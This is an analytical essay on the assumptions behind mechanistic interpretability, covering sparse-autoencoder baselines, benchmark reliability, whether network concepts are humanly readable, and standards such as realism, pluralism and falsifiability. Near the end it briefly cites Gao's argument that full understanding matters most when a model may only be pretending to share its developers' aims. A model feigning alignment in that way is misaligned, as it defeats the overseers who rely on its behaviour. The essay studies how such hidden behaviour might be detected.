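Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Because there were only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines were equally good.

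The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which came closest on interpretability and causal editing, is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculated that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any latent's starting direction, but a latent can learn a lot about a feature without matching it that closely. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, but even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature.

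The interpretability comparison has a similar problem, because the score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines let the encoder learn freely. The Frozen Encoder is therefore the better baseline for this score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Some random latents are readable, which is a useful warning, but this does not show that training the encoder adds nothing.

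The Llama results cast more doubt on causal editing as a test. One of the Frozen Decoder baselines explained none of the variance and predicted concepts no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changed nothing could score about 0.5 by leaving the other facts unchanged, so the test barely distinguishes a working SAE from a useless one in that layer.

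Other standard tests have problems too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used collection. It checked how much scores varied across repeated runs on the same SAE, whether they tracked the truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether they distinguished earlier from later stages of training. It concluded that researchers should stop using two of the tests, and that the rest were noisier and less discriminating than researchers had thought.

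### Whether there is one right dictionary

Better tests would still need a defined target, such as a correct set of features for SAEs to find. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call *canonical* units, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be divided further).

Researchers tested whether smaller SAEs were complete by inserting latents from larger SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If a latent only duplicates what the smaller SAE already represents, inserting it makes the reconstruction worse. Some latents made it worse, but others improved it, so the smaller SAEs had missed some information entirely. The SAEs ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, and each increase in size that the researchers examined in detail added new information.

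Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A meta-SAE would return parts for any set of directions, so readable parts alone are weak evidence that the parts are real. But these parts also resembled latents that smaller SAEs had learned directly from the model's activations, which makes it more likely.

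This does not show which level the model uses. To output Einstein's birthplace, a model might well need a separate feature for him, even if that feature's direction is close to the sum of several others. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task, which makes the dictionary a heuristic rather than an inventory of the model's features.

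### Whether the dictionary is useful

A heuristic should at least be useful in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training. They reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also require little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority "for the moment".

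Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Simple methods without SAEs found misleading correlations and low-quality data about as well as SAEs, which had at first seemed good at these tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this work, adds that probes built on SAEs did not consistently beat other probes even under difficult conditions. The researchers do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

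These comparisons test SAEs fairly as detectors, but test their main purpose less directly. A linear probe needs someone to name the concept and supply examples, whereas an SAE might suggest a concept nobody has thought of. The probes' success also supports one of the assumptions behind SAEs. If a probe can detect harmful intent with a single direction, that information is linearly accessible in the model, even if no latent in the dictionary isolates it.

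### Bad scores, a bad method or a false assumption

These results could mean that the scores are poor tests of SAEs, that SAEs fail to find a model's features, or that models do not have features of the kind SAEs look for.

The evidence for the claim about scores is strong. SAEs can get high interpretability scores on models that have learned nothing, reconstruct activations well with the wrong dictionary, and do almost as well as a trained SAE at causal editing even when they are useless. Korznikov and colleagues moved toward this claim when they revised their paper. They first wrote that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, but in the revision they call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm."

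Sparse autoencoders fail at particular jobs, such as detecting harmful intent or providing a complete list of atomic features. It is harder to show that they fail in general, because poor tests could hide a success. For example, TopK recovered almost all the features in one synthetic setting, but on real activations its frozen versions were competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the synthetic success was an artefact of the simplified data. But it is also possible that TopK found many of Gemma's features and the tests could not detect this.

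These experiments provide little evidence about whether the assumption about features is false. Every vector in the synthetic data was constructed as a sparse sum of feature directions, and most SAE designs still missed over 90% of the features. SAEs can therefore fail even when the assumption is true, just as Jonas and Kording's methods failed on a chip that was modular. Leask and colleagues' combined latents are not evidence against atomic features either, because the sparsity penalty favours combinations even when the model stores their parts separately.

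Korznikov and colleagues tested a weaker assumption that a defender could adopt, that groups of latents carry meaning even if single ones do not. When probes could use the five best latents instead of one, the trained SAEs still beat the best baseline by only 3–8%. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that researchers usually label and alter latents one at a time, which would make little sense if only groups had meaning.

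The best evidence for the original assumption comes from individual latents rather than average scores. The vocabulary alone cannot easily explain a latent that responds to many different words and still has an accurate label, and Heap and colleagues found such latents only in trained models. But an accurate label shows only that people can predict when the latent is active, not that the model uses it as the label suggests.

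## Whether what networks learn can be stated in human terms

Anyone who tries to label a latent assumes that some accurate description of it exists and that people could understand it. Researchers who look for circuits or match algorithms to networks assume the same about whole computations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stated the general form of this readability assumption as a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong version, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence with "implicit explanatory knowledge", such as a network that generalises. In its weak version, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both versions apply only within some "explanatory complexity class", a notion the paper leaves for others to define.

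They define *C*_M as the set of concepts a machine uses and *C*_H as the set of concepts people understand. A concept in *C*_M but not in *C*_H need not be a problem, because people may be able to learn it. *Alien concepts* are those that people could not learn from any explanation, even with plenty of time, written notes and good tools. If the principle is true, few or no alien concepts are vital to how a network behaves.

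Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a "necessary precondition" for the success of mechanistic interpretability, which looks for causal mechanisms inside networks. They mean that if the principle is false, researchers will find too little, not that they will find meaning that isn't there. Even in this sense, "necessary" seems too strong for some purposes. Someone who only wants to detect deception needs the network's representation of deception to be readable, and could succeed even if humans couldn't understand most of the rest.

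### From generalisation to understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expressly offer no argument that the principle is true. But what they write about explanation and learning suggests one:

1. A network generalises when it answers correctly on inputs that were not in its training data.
2. It can do this only by picking up regularities in the data, which leave structure inside the network.
3. Structure is compressibility. A pendulum's motion has structure because an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce a long record of its positions.
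4. To understand something is to grasp an explanation that compresses it, so people can understand what the network has learned.

Suppose a network reads 20 binary digits and answers yes or no. A full table of its answers has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries of one bit each. The network trains on 10,000 examples and then gets all the others right. It could not do that by guessing, so it must have learned a regularity, such as that the answer is yes when more than ten of the digits are ones. That rule replaces the whole table, and anyone who reads it knows what the network computes, though not yet how it does so.

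The second step is less secure than this example suggests. A network might generalise by using a very large number of rules of thumb that each cover a few cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A list of 100,000 such rules could be much shorter than the data and still be too long for anyone to understand.

The last step fails as it stands because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out, a zip file is smaller than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They conclude that explanations are the kind of compression that helps people understand. This definition is sensible, but under it compressibility no longer guarantees an explanation.

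The toy network also has a compressed description that explains nothing. It consists of the training program, its random seed and the 10,000 examples. At 21 bits each, the examples take up 210,000 bits, about a fifth the size of the table. Anyone who runs the program can reproduce the network and all its answers without noticing that the number of ones matters.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks explanation may be universal in the way computation is. Any universal computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some intelligences can understand any other in their class. But simulating a system doesn't require understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could do every multiplication in a language model by hand and still not know why it answered "Paris".

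### What could refute the principle

According to the strong version, every important behaviour has an explanation that people could understand. This is hard to refute, because when researchers fail to explain a behaviour, it may only mean that nobody has found the explanation yet. The claim that every metal dissolves in some acid is hard to refute for the same reason. Gold resists both nitric and hydrochloric acid, but a mixture of the two dissolves it, so a chemist who had only tried each acid separately would have been wrong to declare the claim refuted.

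Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for a mathematical proof, but there is no general way to prove that a network's behaviour lacks a short description. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms there is a length *L* such that nobody can use them to prove, of any particular string, that its shortest description is longer than *L*. If we limit both the length of the description and the time it may take to run, there are only finitely many candidates, and a computer could in principle try them all to find out whether any reproduces the behaviour.

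The limits that matter for people are harder to state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on which concepts its readers already have and what they want to do with it. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that what scientists find intelligible depends on context, changes over time and can be learned. Engineering students now routinely use imaginary numbers, which baffled many mathematicians in the sixteenth century. A claim that people cannot understand something should therefore specify which people and when. However, this also lets a defender of the principle excuse any failure to understand a network, because the next generation might always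 do better.

A testable version would have to fix these things beforehand. For example, one could claim that researchers can explain four out of five behaviours on an agreed list within a year, in at most ten pages each. A programmer who studied one of these explanations for a day would have to predict the model's answers to new inputs with 90% accuracy. A comparison group of programmers should see examples of the model's answers but no explanation, since people can often predict a model's answer just by knowing the right one. These numbers are arbitrary, and failure would refute only this version. But if researchers kept failing as they loosened the limits, the principle without limits would be of little practical use even if it were true.

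Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran tests of roughly this kind in 2020, asking people to predict the outputs of classifiers with and without explanations. They compared five methods on text and tabular data and found clear evidence in only two cases that explanations helped. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. The methods were older ones that did not describe circuits or features, so the results are weak evidence for or against the principle itself, but they suggest that researchers should not rely on the feeling of having understood something.

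### Too complex to summarise

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, expect most attempts to explain networks in human terms to fail. They regard AI models as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections. They think explaining a model from its smallest parts upwards is as misguided as forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule.

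They also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. Such models' weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If such a short explanation were possible, they suggest, developers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

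This is a good argument against an explanation that could replace the model, but most explanations have a narrower purpose. A model's weights presumably store a vast number of facts, but researchers could explain how the model looks up a capital city without listing all the capitals, just as one can explain how a dictionary is organised without defining every word. The limit of a paragraph is also much stricter than anything Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose. People understand cells and economies by reading many books, a chapter at a time. This works only if each chapter makes sense more or less on its own, so a long explanation of a network is useful to people only if the modularity assumption is at least roughly true.

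Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity serves to handle unusual cases, and that these are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that correctly predicts 99% of a model's answers might miss the ones that do harm. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that explaining leads learners to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. A test of the principle should therefore specify which inputs count, as well as how many of the model's answers people must predict correctly.

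Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend trying to understand models, and they favour *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them, for example, to make a model more honest. This approach drops the focus on small components but keeps much of the readability assumption, because a researcher who looks for a pattern that corresponds to honesty assumes that the model represents something people have a word for.

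### Teaching people new concepts

Even if a network's concepts don't match any existing words, people may be able to learn them. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that humans and machines have different concepts and need new words to communicate about them. They gave a language model new words that controlled the length and variety of its answers. This demonstration shows that a model can learn a word for something people want, but not that people can learn a model's concepts, because people already understand length and variety.

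In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a system that had reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human supervision. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people do not yet have but can learn.

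This is the most direct evidence that a concept can lie outside *C*_H and still not be alien. But it comes from only four people, all among the best in the world at the task, and it covers only the concepts they were shown, not everything AlphaZero uses. Practice can also improve performance, so the result would be most convincing if the players improved more on positions that involved the new concepts than on equally hard positions that did not.

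Learning a concept is also different from being able to state it. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell. A grandmaster might learn to find AlphaZero's moves from examples without being able to say what the moves have in common. The grandmaster would then have acquired the concept, but researchers would still have no description to test against the network's activations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people can learn what networks have learned than that they can describe it, as the readability assumption requires.

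### Labels that do not fit

Many existing descriptions of what networks learn are unreliable. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Anthropic's claims about SAE features, using openly available SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1. They proposed that a feature is human-interpretable only if it reliably activates when a certain concept occurs in the input, and changing the feature changes the corresponding concept in the output. Anthropic had reported such changes in output. When its researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model's directions to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

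Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effects but found that these depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

The mistake in the paper's title is less damaging to the readability assumption than it may seem. "Coffee" and "coffins" have little in common except their first four letters. If a feature responds to those letters, the fault would lie with the label "coffee", since "words beginning with coff" is correct and just as easy to understand. The dependence on context is more serious, because a description that holds only in some layers and contexts needs a list of exceptions, which may grow too long to be useful.

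*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) tested two older ways of finding meaning in language models, one of which uses pictures of which words an attention head attends to. By the middle layers, the vector at each position had become a mixture of several words, so a line between two positions no longer connected just two words. A line from "Labradoodle" to "dog" therefore doesn't by itself show that the head has recognised a kind of dog. When Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the words' vectors or swapped their positions, the pictures still appeared to show grammatical structure.

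The other method tries to predict the properties that people associate with a word from the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Success is supposed to show that the vector encodes those properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled properties, and also measured the highest score the method could reach by predicting each list of properties from itself:

| List of properties | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling for shuffled |
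|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The McRae and Buchanan scores measure how well the top ten predictions match the listed properties, and the Binder scores are correlations with people's ratings.

The real properties scored about two and a half to three times as high as the shuffled ones and came closer to their ceiling on every list, which does not support Abdelhalim and colleagues' claim that the shuffled properties did nearly as well. Still, shuffled properties should not be predictable at all, so part of the score has nothing to do with meaning. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct categories, such as "animal" for a dog, with random ones, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. How surprising that is depends on how many of the properties are categories.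 These results make scores reported without a baseline less convincing, but they are not evidence that the vectors lack meaning.

### The words a model is ready to say

Instead of labelling a model's directions themselves, researchers can look for directions that correspond to words the model could say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activation *h* would change the model's final layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*_ℓ. Each word in the model's vocabulary then gets a score from

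softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*)),

where *W*_U is the matrix that normally turns the final layer into scores for the next word, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, a high score means that the activation generally disposes the model to say the word at some point, even if it isn't about to say it now.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers gave a high score to "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the predicted answer for 70% of 50 such questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is stronger evidence than showing only that a label predicts when a direction is active, because the word also predicted the effect of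 changing the model's activations.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations made up of a few such word directions the *J-space*. Typically, about 25 of these directions were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions from a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero, but it could still judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic writes that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

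People may still be able to understand the other 90%. The method finds only concepts that the model is ready to express as a single token, so "prompt injection", for instance, shows up as two separate words. People can also describe things that the model is not ready to say. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it had to track the length of each line, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. In both cases, "the length of the line" clearly describes what the model was tracking.

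Variance is also a poor measure of importance, and the weak version of the principle is about "most important behaviour". Researchers have to decide which behaviour to count before they can test it, because much of a model's multi-step reasoning depends on the J-space, but most of its behaviour hardly does if every word it predicts is counted.

Even where the J-space matters most, it provides a list of words rather than an explanation. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "spider", "legs" and "eight" show which concepts are present but not how the model combines them. At some positions, they could not make sense of the words at all. Readers can fill in the missing steps in the spider example because they already know how many legs a spider has. Such a list would help them much less if the model solved a problem in a way nobody had thought of.

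## What interpretability research must assume for its methods to be legitimate

How much modularity and readability interpretability research must assume depends on the standard an explanation has to meet. A list of words that a model is poised to output may be enough for early warning of trouble, but not for learning how the model reached its answer. Work on the foundations of interpretability is similarly divided. Some researchers hold that an explanation must name things that really exist inside the model, while others ask only that it survive certain tests or help with a task. The choice of standard matters most when somebody wants to declare a model safe.

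### Real parts and useful ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set the strictest standard. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level:** It explains the neural network itself, not the software around it, such as the program that picks each word from the network's probabilities.
- **Ontic:** It refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause and an effect, but there is no aether.
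- **Causal-mechanistic:** It follows the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" names something real but leaves out the steps.
- **Falsifiable:** It makes predictions that a test could contradict.

The ontic condition commits them to realism. They think a network that generalises contains an *ur-explanation*, an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is stricter than the faithfulness test for the IOI circuit, which compared only outputs.

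Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. They rely instead on the *no miracles argument*. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to networks, which predict new data so well that their representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions have the expected effects, it probably describes what the network does.

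But success is weak evidence if false explanations often succeed too. Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate explanations is true and that 5% of the false ones pass the test. About 50 false explanations will pass for every true one, so an explanation that passes has only a 2% chance of being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi know that an earlier version of the no miracles argument failed because it ignored how rare true explanations are, and they refer to a later version that avoids this mistake. Applying that version to networks still requires some idea of how often false explanations pass, and the thousands of perfect explanations for XOR networks suggest that the rate may be high. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore argues that realists may look for the one true algorithm, but that they first need evidence that could single it out.

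When the evidence fails to do so, realists can turn to other reasons for preferring one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two teams studied networks that had learned the same mathematical task. Each team published a mechanism that seemed valid, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect a dozen or so *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three of these the most important for choosing:

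- *Simplicity* can mean naming few entities, having a short description, or following from a short program.
- *Fruitfulness* is success on data that the researchers did not have when they came up with the explanation.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if small changes to it only make it worse.

An explanation *E* can be defined as hard to vary if no small edit raises its score, log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k*(*E*) is the explanation's complexity. Suppose someone explains an attention head as copying names, and a critic wants to add an exception for names beginning with Q. If the exception takes 10 bits to state and makes the observed data eight times as probable, it gains only 3 bits, because 8 = 2³. The score falls by 7, so we should keep the original explanation. If the exception gained 12 bits, the score would rise by 2 and we should accept it.

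Another virtue is *co-explanation*, the ability to account for several observations together:

log [P(*x*_1, ..., *x*_n | *E*) / (P(*x*_1 | *E*) × ... × P(*x*_n | *E*))].

If two heads are each active on half of all prompts, multiplying their separate probabilities gives "both active" a probability of ¼. An explanation on which they are always active together gives it ½, a gain of one bit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that circuit research does badly by this measure, because researchers usually explain each task separately even when the circuits share components.

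Explanatory virtues such as simplicity do not always single out one explanation. *Dead Salmons* describes a small model whose two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, so any criterion that treats the two sides alike ranks them equally. It is also unclear why a simpler explanation of a network should be more likely to be true. If a network reaches its outputs by a redundant and messy route, the simplest explanation that fits will be false. Researchers could test whether the virtues track truth by taking networks whose mechanisms they already know and counting how often the more virtuous of two explanations is correct.

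Williams and colleagues think much of this search for the right explanation rests on a mistake. They point out that one biologist may study an ecosystem and another the organs of a single animal. Similarly, a firing neuron is a simple component in an account of the brain, but the firing has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels opening and closing. Neither description is more real than the other. They suggest viewing *feature splitting* the same way. When researchers enlarge a sparse autoencoder, one latent often splits into several narrower ones, which many people regard as a problem because they expect a single correct set of features. On this pluralist view, a coarse dictionary may be better for controlling outputs and a fine one for detecting deception, and each decomposition should be judged by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

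The pluralist argument is persuasive about levels of detail, because an account of ion channels does not contradict an account of the neuron they belong to. It does not resolve the conflict between the two inconsistent mechanisms. If one team claims that a component carries out a certain step and the other denies it, they cannot both be right, even if their purposes differ. Pluralists must also name the purpose before they see the results, since almost any decomposition is useful for something.

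### Claims that can fail

Realists and pluralists both want explanations that tests could refute, and some authors make this the main requirement. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised researchers for relying too much on intuition. They gave the example of the bell curve, whose values cluster around the centre in one dimension but, contrary to intuition, form a thin shell around it in many dimensions. If a point has 1,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, its squared distance from the centre averages 1,000, and nearly all such points lie about √1,000 ≈ 32 units from the centre. Activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, and intuitions about them can go wrong just as easily.

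Leavitt and Morcos's main example was the study of single neurons. A researcher who has seen which images excite a neuron easily assumes that those images represent what it normally does, that it is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that other neurons are like it. Leavitt and Morcos collected evidence against all three assumptions. A neuron that responds to random static may have a plain grey square as its calculated ideal input, although in practice it never responds strongly to anything like that. Removing a famous "sentiment neuron" from one language model hardly affected its ability to detect sentiment. Experiments that removed neurons with a strong preference for one class of input had mixed results, and in some of them these neurons mattered no more than neurons without a clear preference.

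Removing a neuron cannot show whether the network needed to develop it, because the rest of the network learned to work with it in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that responded more strongly to one class than to others. The networks performed about as well as usual, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that networks can perform well without such neurons, but weaker evidence about networks trained without the penalty, which may still rely on them.

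To show what they wanted instead, Leavitt and Morcos improved a hypothesis step by step:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. Nothing could refute this, because nobody knows what "foundation" means.
2. If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons. A test could refute this, but finding a few such neurons would prove little.
3. If accuracy depends on selective neurons, removing them should lower it.
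4. Removing a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction for curves that runs across many neurons should do more damage.

The last version includes a rival hypothesis, so we would learn something from either outcome. It also compares two forms of the modularity assumption, which differ in whether the parts are neurons or directions.

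Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that findings must be reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the masculine form could therefore represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it may not be. Both readings fit the training data perfectly, and repeating the experiment would not separate them. Only sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs can do that. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against their three standards, and none met them all. Probing came closest, with a clear pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are brief overall judgements made without a scoring procedure, so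 they are only a rough guide.

Falsificationism is less helpful for heuristics, because a heuristic such as "look for directions in activation space" is advice, which no experiment can refute. Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition has to come first and insist only that researchers turn it into hypotheses. But they don't say how many failed hypotheses should make a researcher abandon the intuition. A claim can also pass a test it might have failed and still be worthless if the method of analysis tends to make claims pass.

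In 2009, neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon to show what happens when an analysis leaves out the usual correction for the number of tests. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which divides the brain into thousands of small cubes and tests each one, found places where the signal was related to the photographs. If every test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, a scan with 8,000 cubes will produce about eight false alarms.

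*Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to fix. Its example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations. The problem is harder when an effect is far too large to be chance but no larger than in a random network. Leavitt and Morcos had already described such a case, in which several methods for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network gave nearly the same pictures after all its weights had been reset. Many of these pictures resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

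The remedy is a null baseline, like those in the studies of wiring and of sparse autoencoders. If the trained network scores higher than all of *B* randomised copies, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. Other baselines are useful for narrower questions. For example, resetting a single block helps show whether a result depends on what that block learned.

A baseline cannot choose between two explanations that both beat it, so *Dead Salmons* also asks whether an explanation is identifiable. It describes an interpretability task by three choices: the questions an explanation should answer, the explanations researchers will allow, and a measure *D* of how wrong an answer is. The error of explanation *e* is then

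*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*).

An interpretability task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest error, ignoring unimportant differences between explanations. If several tie, researchers should report them all. Ties commonly have one of two causes. If many descriptions predict the same data, it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the same behavior, researchers need more targeted interventions.

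This scheme treats the modularity and readability assumptions as restrictions on which explanations to allow, and it makes those assumptions testable. If even the best explanation built from linear features has a large error, that counts against the assumption that the features are linear. The test works only if the researchers searched well enough to find the best explanation, and only if the allowed explanations are not so flexible that one of them would always fit.

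A researcher could still choose the three elements to favour a preferred explanation. *Dead Salmons* concedes this and asks only that researchers disclose their choices. Random networks can also be misleading baselines, because they preserve structure from the text. A method that does as well on a random network as on a trained one may have found real structure that the network did not learn.

### Useful pieces or the whole network

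All of these standards concern whether an explanation is correct. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to judge research mainly by whether it helps. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a *proxy task* with measurable results to stand in for it. They recommend trying simple methods, such as prompts and probes, before complicated ones, and they accept partial understanding if it improves the results. The same team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than probes at detecting harmful intent, after years in which the readable latents had looked like progress.

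Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defended the aim of understanding networks fully. He argued that such understanding is most valuable when a model's behaviour fits more than one hypothesis, as when the model may only be pretending to share its developers' aims. He compared it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing at each step, instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. Future models may also differ greatly from present ones, and he expected real understanding to carry over better than tricks that happen to work. He argued that ambitious research does get feedback, since researchers can measure whether their circuits are becoming smaller and more faithful.

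The strongest objection to Nanda's approach is that a proxy task needs known answers. Researchers can measure how well a method finds a secret they planted, but not how well it finds one that a model acquired unnoticed. A useful method can also produce false discoveries, because it can do well on a benchmark by chance or for reasons unrelated to the explanation, so pragmatists need baselines too. The main objection to Gao's approach is that complete understanding may be impossible or come too late. His team's readable models were small and needed far more computation than ordinary ones. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on predictions about how closely proxy tasks will resemble the problems of future models and how soon anyone could fully explain a large network.

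A theory of how networks learn could help both sides. Researchers called for one in April 2026, partly to give the field's working assumptions a mathematical form. For now, researchers who assume that features are linear can mostly justify this only by citing other cases where the assumption worked. If a theorem specified which data and training methods produce linear features, researchers could use it to decide where to trust the heuristic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want general laws. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in a forest without learning how beetles evolved. But theorems usually describe simplified networks, and the main proofs about linear features cover only the last layer. A researcher who applied such a theorem to a whole language model would again be relying on a heuristic, and the proof would make this easier to miss.

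Interpretability research usually starts from the premise that neural networks are black boxes, which the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest denied in 2026. She is clearly right if "black box" means that something is hidden. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network's whole calculation for an input amounts to a formal proof that it gives the resulting output, though the proof is rarely illuminating. But the term can also mean that people cannot yet say why a network behaves as it does, and rejecting the label does not explain that behavior.

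Few of these authors discuss modularity and readability by name, but their arguments imply different requirements:

| Position | Modularity | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | The network has real internal variables, linked in an unbroken causal chain | People can understand most of what is important |
| Pluralist | At least one division serves the purpose | Some level of description makes sense to the people who need it |
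| Falsificationist | Nothing in advance, but every claim about a part must risk failure | A label must predict what happens on new inputs |
| Statistical | A declared restriction, with the remaining error reported | The same |
| Pragmatic | The signal needed for the task is separate enough to use | Researchers can tell what the signal indicates |
| Full reverse engineering | The whole network, or a sparse equivalent, divides into parts people can study | People can understand every important part and how the parts combine |

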